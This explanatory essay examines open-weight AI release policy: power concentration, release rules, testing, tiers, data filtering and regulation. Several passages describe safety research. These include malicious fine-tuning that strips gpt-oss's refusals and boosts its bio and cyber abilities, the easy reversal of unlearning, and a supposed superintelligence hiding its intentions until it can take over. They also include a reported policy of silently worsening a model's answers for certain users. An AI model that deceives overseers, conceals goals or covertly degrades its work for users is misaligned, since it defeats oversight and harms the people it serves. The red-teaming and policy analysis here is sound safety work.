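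Musk said something similar when he helped to found OpenAI, arguing in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, gives a recent example of what he fears. Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training a competing system. It reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

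Amodei replies to the fourth step. He says open weights only partly help, because people still need computing power to run the models. If a company can run a million copies of a model and a university can run a hundred, publishing the weights leaves the company ahead by ten thousand to one. Konwinski largely accepts the premise, noting that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars in all and that computing power on that scale is scarce. He wants a *research commons*, a shared institution with its own computing power and access to the best models, rather than unconditional openness. He admits that its budget could not match those of the largest laboratories.

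Despite this reply, open weights still have some use against concentration. Bostrom points out that one company or a small group could make a decisive discovery and keep it secret, but would struggle to get hold of most of the world's computing power. If the software is public, power depends on who has computing power, which governments and rich companies in many countries already have. This is an improvement for anyone who fears a single laboratory more than the existing powers, but it does little for a country with neither chips nor money. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* adds that Amodei's own proposals, such as chip controls and mandatory testing, favour whoever already owns the computing power.

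Another difficulty is that the leader has the least reason to publish. In the model by Mladenovic and colleagues, a laboratory just ahead of a close rival keeps its weights private, and this is the laboratory that could gain a dangerous, lasting advantage. Open models from laboratories that are behind may arrive too late to help, because a lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast, and because the leader may be using a stronger model internally. Only a law could reliably make the leader publish, and the law Gold proposes would exempt that internal model.

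Spreading power has its own danger. Bostrom worries that some technology will make destruction easy and defence very hard. If many independent groups have it, one will eventually use it, by accident or on purpose. He thinks a world with some means of coordinating everyone may be safer, though it could also go wrong.

Open weights work better against ordinary market power. Björkegren cites evidence that open models' share of one marketplace changes with their relative price and ability, which suggests that they compete with closed ones. Models a few months behind the frontier can compete in this way whether the period is short or long.

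### Are closed laboratories the nearer danger?

In November 2026 danielms argued that governments should stop frontier development but needn't ban open weights, because self-improving AI will appear inside a closed laboratory first. He thinks companies won't regulate themselves, and points to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI development.

The claim that self-improvement will appear inside the laboratories is well supported. They have the strongest models and the computing power, and they say they are trying to achieve it. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much of their research as possible to AI, which necessarily means less human oversight. In February 2026, Dean Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that this would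 happen "almost entirely behind closed doors".

How soon it will happen is less certain. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, reports in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that some researchers attribute Anthropic's progress to its spending on computing power, which has grown even faster. METR rejected that explanation, but readers can't check much of its evidence. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic had a reason to appear to be accelerating, because it was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Even Ball, who thinks people exaggerate the danger, wants laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little human oversight. Such laws would mainly restrict the leading laboratories.

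All this is a reason to monitor closed laboratories more carefully, but it doesn't make open release safe. If governments stopped frontier development tomorrow, open developers a few months behind could soon catch up with the leaders, and they would become the new frontier unless the pause also applied to them. Publishing the leaders' weights would be worse, because rivals and governments with enough computing power could continue the research.

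The argument is strongest against restricting models well behind the frontier. These models are unlikely to start self-improvement, and a fight over them could use up political support that a pause would need. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* also expresses little concern about them for now, because closed frontier models six months ahead would give some warning.

### Habits that are hard to break

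A long period gives people time to prepare, but it also gives them time to get used to open models. Bostrom thought that early openness could become locked in, either because publishing becomes part of the field's culture or because developers make promises they can't easily break. The chance that developers fail to stop releasing models would then grow with every year of release. If such a failure would do as much harm as 100 years of openness would do good, and each year of release raises the chance of failure by one percentage point, the added expected harm cancels that year's benefit. If each year raises the chance by more than that, a longer period would count against openness.

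Many people already depend on open models. Krikorian says 79% of developers build with them. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders who responded used them in their products. Xataka's *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad* counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. If releases stopped, the existing models would keep working, but their users would miss the next ones and have good reason to complain.

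This makes legislation difficult. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require safety plans and incident reports and would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. TheZvi says in *AI #179 Part 2* that the first analysis he saw accepted that the bill would not kill open-source AI but called it awful because a regulator could change the thresholds later. His account isn't neutral, since he supports rules of this kind and has little patience with the critics, but it suggests that supporters of open models will resist a power to restrict releases even before anyone uses it.

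Individual developers, by contrast, can stop releasing their models openly quite easily. OpenAI published the code and weights of its first GPT model but now keeps its best models closed, and Meta and Alibaba have more recently withheld flagship models. A whole country may be able to change course as easily. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) observes that open models have suited both the Chinese government and the country's AI companies, but that limits may now be necessary. Beijing proposed its export controls three months later.

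Habit is probably a smaller problem than competition. In the model by Mladenovic and colleagues, a team's reason to publish depends on its position relative to its rivals, whereas the danger depends on what its model can do. As AI improves over a long period, even the developer in fifth place will eventually have a dangerous model, and that developer will gain as much from publishing as it did when its models were harmless. Stopping it may require a law, which a large population of users would make harder to pass.

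Some people therefore want to oppose even harmless releases now, to set a precedent. Greenblatt isn't persuaded, because campaigners would have to fight hard for a restriction they don't much believe in, and because he doubts that large companies and governments will want to publish models that can speed up AI research. He accepts that these companies and governments might underestimate what a model can do.

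The Manhattan Institute would instead make releases more regular. To get an antitrust exemption that lets them cooperate on security, laboratories would have to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk tests. A schedule would strengthen users' expectation of release, but they would know from the start that a model could fail its tests and stay closed.

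## Which release rules do not depend on guessing the date?

A developer doesn't have to predict when AI will become dangerous if it bases its release decision on something observable, such as a test result or an actual attack. Five such rules come up often in the debate, and they handle early and late danger quite differently.

| Rule | If dangerous models come soon | If they are many years away |
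| --- | --- | --- |
| Test each model before release | Good tests stop the first dangerous one | Models pass, and users wait a few weeks |
| Announce now what would end open release | The developer stops at a point everyone already knows | Releases continue as before |
| Publish the weights after a delay | Defenders get a head start, but the dangerous model still comes out | Researchers lose some months with every model |
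| Keep dangerous abilities out of the weights | The public version lacks them | Honest specialists get a weaker model for no gain in safety |
| Restrict releases after the first serious harm | Some people suffer the harm, and the models already published stay public | Nobody loses anything |

A developer can combine these rules. They still require some prediction. A test before release, for example, requires a guess about what people will be able to do with the model next year. But that is a smaller guess than a forecast for 2045, and people find out much sooner whether it was right.

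### Testing the worst version of a model

Developers of open-weight models used to estimate harm mainly by reporting how often the model refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to the harm published weights could do, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method *malicious fine-tuning* in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

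They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power who couldn't train such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. It then refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They also trained it to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking, with tools such as a web browser. They left out self-improvement because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level and that a little extra training wouldn't change this.

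The retrained model did slightly better than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the rest. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was well below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It also did worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the second-highest level in its safety policy, in both biology and hacking.

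OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models. The retrained version was generally the strongest in biology, but on most tests at least one existing open model did about as well as the version OpenAI planned to publish. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability without advancing the frontier much. Their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

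OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But gpt-oss was about as good as o3, which may not have left much of a safety margin. OpenAI was by then treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the existing models used for comparison keep changing, and that OpenAI made its judgement under its own rules with no outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. Publishing gpt-oss also made the next release look safer by comparison.

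This objection applies to only half of OpenAI's method. Besides asking what gpt-oss added to other models, OpenAI asked whether its most dangerous version reached High, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. That definition stays the same however many models rivals publish. A developer can therefore prevent drift by treating this level as a fixed limit and comparing its model with others only if it falls below the limit. The drawback is that the developer would have to keep a model closed even after a rival had published an equally dangerous one. A developer can also rewrite its own limit, which is a good reason to have somebody outside the company check.

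Tests can also miss abilities that people only later learn to bring out. Meta published its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. In February 2025, researchers published a set of about 1,000 worked examples that developers can use to cheaply train an ordinary language model to reason at length before answering. Nobody testing Llama 3 before its release could have included that technique.

It is harder to decide what to do when the tests are inconclusive. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately well-resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A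 developer that publishes unless tests prove danger will eventually publish something dangerous that the tests missed. Requiring proof of safety instead may soon prevent it from publishing anything near the frontier, even if real danger is decades away.

As a partial remedy, the same paper suggests specifying the attacker before testing begins, including their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. OpenAI did some of this, so its result is a claim about attackers with a certain budget and level of skill, and other people can check it. It is much weaker evidence about a government that could spend a hundred times as much.

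### Sorting models into tiers

Developers still need a rule for turning test results into release decisions. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release, in which developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can control its risks. More capable models would face stricter conditions. Their later article adds that the weights of some future models might go only to verified users with approved purposes, much as some medical databases are open only to approved researchers. But weights can leak from approved users, as those of Meta's first Llama model did within about a week.

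If dangerous models are still far away, most models would fall into the lower tiers and be released after routine checks. But this depends on what evidence the people running the scheme accept as credible. If they demand proof of safety, the tiers could keep nearly every model closed.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, is interesting partly because of who wrote it. Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, developed it with Z.ai, the company that published GLM-5.3. It sorts models into three zones:

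- **Green:** the risk is acceptable even if people remove the safeguards or retrain the model for harm, so the developer publishes the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release or access for vetted researchers.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a line in an area such as cyberattack or biology, and the developer suspends the release.

To place a model, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it could do after retraining, and how well society could withstand the harm. Because of the last factor, a model's placement can change over time, and nobody has to predict when. A model could be red this year and green in three years if by then software companies have repaired the flaws it can find and DNA manufacturers check their orders properly.

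The framework gives no formula for weighing the four considerations and calls for a holistic judgement, so a company that wants to publish can easily persuade itself that society is resilient enough. The framework also reserves the most intensive tests and outside audits for open models that surpass the closed frontier, and recommends only light checks for those well below it. But the frontier moves, so an open model that is a year behind it in 2029 may be far more capable than any model of 2026 and still get the lightest checks. Özcan and colleagues complained about the same drift. The red lines and periodic reviews of the thresholds offer some protection, but it would be simpler to let a model's own abilities determine how thoroughly the developer tests it.

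The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Z.ai first let vetted security partners examine the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Yet the tests by Anthropic and Irregular showed that the published model's safeguards were weak. The staged release may have helped the partners prepare, but it didn't produce lasting safeguards. The framework acknowledges that most of the controls for a yellow model stop working once its weights are public. It would therefore be safer to withhold a yellow model's weights until the model becomes green.

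### Announcing the stopping point

Some safety researchers want developers who publish near-frontier weights to say, with each release, that they will stop publishing them at some point and which findings would make them stop. They fear that unconditional enthusiasm for open source will make stopping harder later. A clear announcement would reduce the chance that developers fail to stop, which matters as much in the break-even calculation as the length of the period. It would also warn businesses not to count on every future model being free.

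Many companies have partly adopted rules that do not depend on guessing the date. Since an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, they have usually set out such promises in a *frontier safety policy*, a set of if-then commitments that a company writes for itself. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* explains that a company may limit a model to verified users if it crosses a lower threshold, and may withhold it from the public entirely if it crosses a higher one. Nearly all the published policies have thresholds for cyberattacks and for biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

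Under these policies, outsiders can't tell when a company will stop publishing weights. Meta already had such a policy when it published its Llama 4 models in 2025, but Özcan and colleagues point out that it released no assessment of the models against the policy, which didn't require it to disclose one. Z.ai has now endorsed, but not promised to follow, the recommendation that developers suspend a release when a model crosses a red line. The detailed red lines are in a companion document by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy treats releasing weights as a separate decision, but it relies at least partly on comparisons with other models, so its standard could shift as those models change.

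A full commitment would name the test, the result that ends open release, and the people who run the test. The limit should be lower than for a closed model, because others will improve the weights after release. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test, that the developer's own attempts at harmful retraining usually add 10, and that better techniques may add another 10 over the next few years. The developer should then stop publishing weights at 60. If its models gain 10 points a year, this margin ends open release two years before a model would be dangerous as released, whether that happens early or late.

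A company may break even a precise promise under pressure, because if it stops, it will lose users to rivals that don't. No frontier safety policy has yet had a serious test of this kind. But when a promise is precise, everyone can see whether the company has broken it. Nobody can say whether Zuckerberg kept his 2025 promise to be careful about what Meta opened, because he never said what being careful meant.

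### Publishing after a delay

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing smaller versions first. Developers now more often show the full model to a few people before releasing it to everyone, as Z.ai did. Either practice becomes a general rule if the developer promises to release the weights after a certain time or event.

The forum post *Some thoughts on open-source AI* suggests that open models should ideally lag a year or two behind the frontier, so that the world can prepare for large risks. Its author thought they already did. If open models looked likely to catch up, the author would require a period of "responsible disclosure". In computer security, this means that researchers tell a software company about a flaw before they tell the public. For AI, developers would let people use a model in their defences, perhaps through an interface, before publishing its weights. Open models are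 now only months behind, so the condition for this rule has probably been met.

The delay could be fixed at, say, six months. Anyone can check whether a developer has kept to that, and users can plan for the release. But no single length suits both Mozilla and a hospital. A delay that lasts until defenders are ready fits the purpose better, but some defender will always be unready, which gives a developer an excuse to keep the model closed permanently. One compromise is a fixed period that the developer can extend only by naming a specific unfinished repair and a date for completing it.

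The developer could also wait until somebody else publishes an equally capable model. Publishing its own would then add little risk, and it would not need to choose how many months to wait. This rule works for one cautious company among several bold ones, but if every company adopted it, nobody would publish first.

Delaying a release does little against a danger that people can't fix in time, such as a new pathogen, so the rule needs a test that can cancel the release as well as postpone it. If no danger is near, the delay still prevents some research with each new model. On the earlier guess that closure prevents a quarter of the research, a six-month delay would prevent about six weeks' worth.

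### Leaving dangerous abilities out

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the ability to do what it refuses. An attacker would find it harder to teach the model an ability it had never learned. The most direct way to keep a model from learning a dangerous ability is to remove dangerous material from its training data. Several research groups have done this, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls it one of the most durable defences. In their studies, models trained on filtered data withstood harmful retraining far better than models that developers had tried to fix after training, and did as well on unrelated tasks.

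OpenAI got less encouraging results when it filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After both had been trained to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini in biology. Halving the data apparently made little difference, perhaps because the other half was enough to learn from. The result doesn't show whether much stricter filtering would have worked.

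Filtering has other limits. A model that never learned a fact can still use it if somebody supplies the relevant document. Researchers also don't know exactly which training material produces which ability.

*Unlearning*, which is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, has done worse. According to the framework, unlearning methods tend to hide dangerous knowledge without removing it, and very little retraining, even on unrelated material, has been enough to restore it.

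A newer method is meant to provide the benefits of filtering without training two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add separate modules to a model before training. During training, they control which parts of the network each kind of material changes, so that most of what the model learns about virology, for example, ends up in one module. Removing that module should leave a model similar to one trained without the virology data.

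Researchers tested module removal on simple made-up stories and on realistic material about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised programming. Removing a module disabled the intended ability and preserved the others. The removed ability was also harder to restore by retraining than an unlearned one, but this is a low bar because unlearning resists retraining so poorly. According to the framework, modular methods have so far been demonstrated only at small scale.

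If the method works on frontier models, developers would have options between fully open and fully closed. A developer could publish a model without its virology module and give the full version to approved laboratories. If the module later proved harmless, the developer could publish that too. Delaying only the risky part would preserve most of the option value of waiting while depriving everyone else of much less.

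The method suits biology better than the other two dangers. Most programmers never need to know how to modify a virus, but finding a security flaw requires much the same understanding of code as fixing one. The ability to do AI research would be even harder to separate, because it consists largely of programming and scientific reasoning. Trying to remove either ability would probably make the model much less useful.

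### Waiting for the first serious harm

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the case for waiting in August 2026. He is neutral about open weights and doubts that they can last, but thinks people who worry about AI shouldn't spend their efforts on banning them. His argument goes like this:

1. The public hates preparing for a disaster but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, after one has begun. His examples include the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Covid.
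2. Campaigning for early action therefore costs a great deal of political support, and is worthwhile only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.
3. Waiting would be too late for a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win.
4. It wouldn't be too late for hacking. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed.
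5. It probably wouldn't be too late for biological attacks either. Most people who attempt them fail, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective. An anthrax campaign that would have killed one person will then kill two, and the government will panic and ban everything.

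Supporters of open weights are also powerful and sincere, so Alexander expects that fighting them now would fail. He would be shocked if defenders could cope, but he accepts that the supporters may be right about this, and he thinks open weights could do enough good to deserve the chance. He wants people who worry about AI to say honestly what they expect and then wait. They could still support policies that are good for other reasons, even if those policies also hurt open weights.

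He also gives what he considers the best objection. Biological attacks are rare and AI improves fast, so AI could go from making them twice as effective to making them a thousand times as effective before anyone attempts one, and the first warning would be a catastrophe. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should be enough to get people's attention.

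Alexander's rule still depends on a forecast, in this case of how quickly AI improves compared with how often people try to misuse it. A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. That would leave nine years for a warning if effectiveness doubled every year, but only three if it doubled every four months. If someone carried out a noticeable attack with AI's help once every two years on average, the chance of no warning would be about 1% over nine years and 22% over three. If AI also tripled the number of attacks, as Alexander's reply suggests it might, the chance over three years would fall back to about 1%.

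Even after a warning, developers can't recall models that are already public. At the faster pace, if the first noticeable attack came 18 months after AI had doubled the effectiveness of such attacks, the best public models would by then make them about 45 times as effective. Investigators would also have to show that the attacker had used an open model, which is hard when the developer can't see who is using it or how.

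The security crisis of October 2026 was a partial test of whether a shock leads to a ban on open-weight models. Amazon still published a new one on 1 December, but governments had little reason to blame open weights because researchers had used closed models to find the worst flaws.

Alexander's argument is much stronger as advice to campaigners with limited political support than as a rule for developers. A company can hold back its own dangerous model without persuading Congress or defeating a coalition, and it can do so before anyone is hurt.

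### What the law requires

Governments have mostly required companies to disclose how they manage risks, but have let them decide whether to publish weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that American and British government bodies have recognised restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear procedure exists for deciding when to impose them.

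In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on AI set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish how they govern and reduce risks. In July 2026, Amodei was still asking for mandatory tests, and the FRONTIER Act was still a bill. The federal centre CAISI has tested several Chinese open models. This testing shows what those models can do, but CAISI can't stop a company in China from publishing them.

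The European Union goes further. According to the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, even if they publish the weights. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice describes how to do this. Since developers can't easily monitor a model after publishing it, the code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release and to tell users about the risks. Anyone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks takes on a developer's duties for the new version. Criminals will ignore this rule, but it may influence companies that adapt open models.

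China's 2023 rules for generative AI services cover both open and closed models, but they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. The country's cybersecurity standards committee recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules and tell users which uses they prohibit. Of the export controls Beijing proposed in October 2026, only the requirement to register exports in advance took effect immediately.

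None of these laws sets a level of ability above which a developer must keep its weights private. Governments also haven't settled who is responsible when someone alters a published model and uses it to cause harm. For now, a developer in any of the three places has to set its own limit on what it releases if it wants one.
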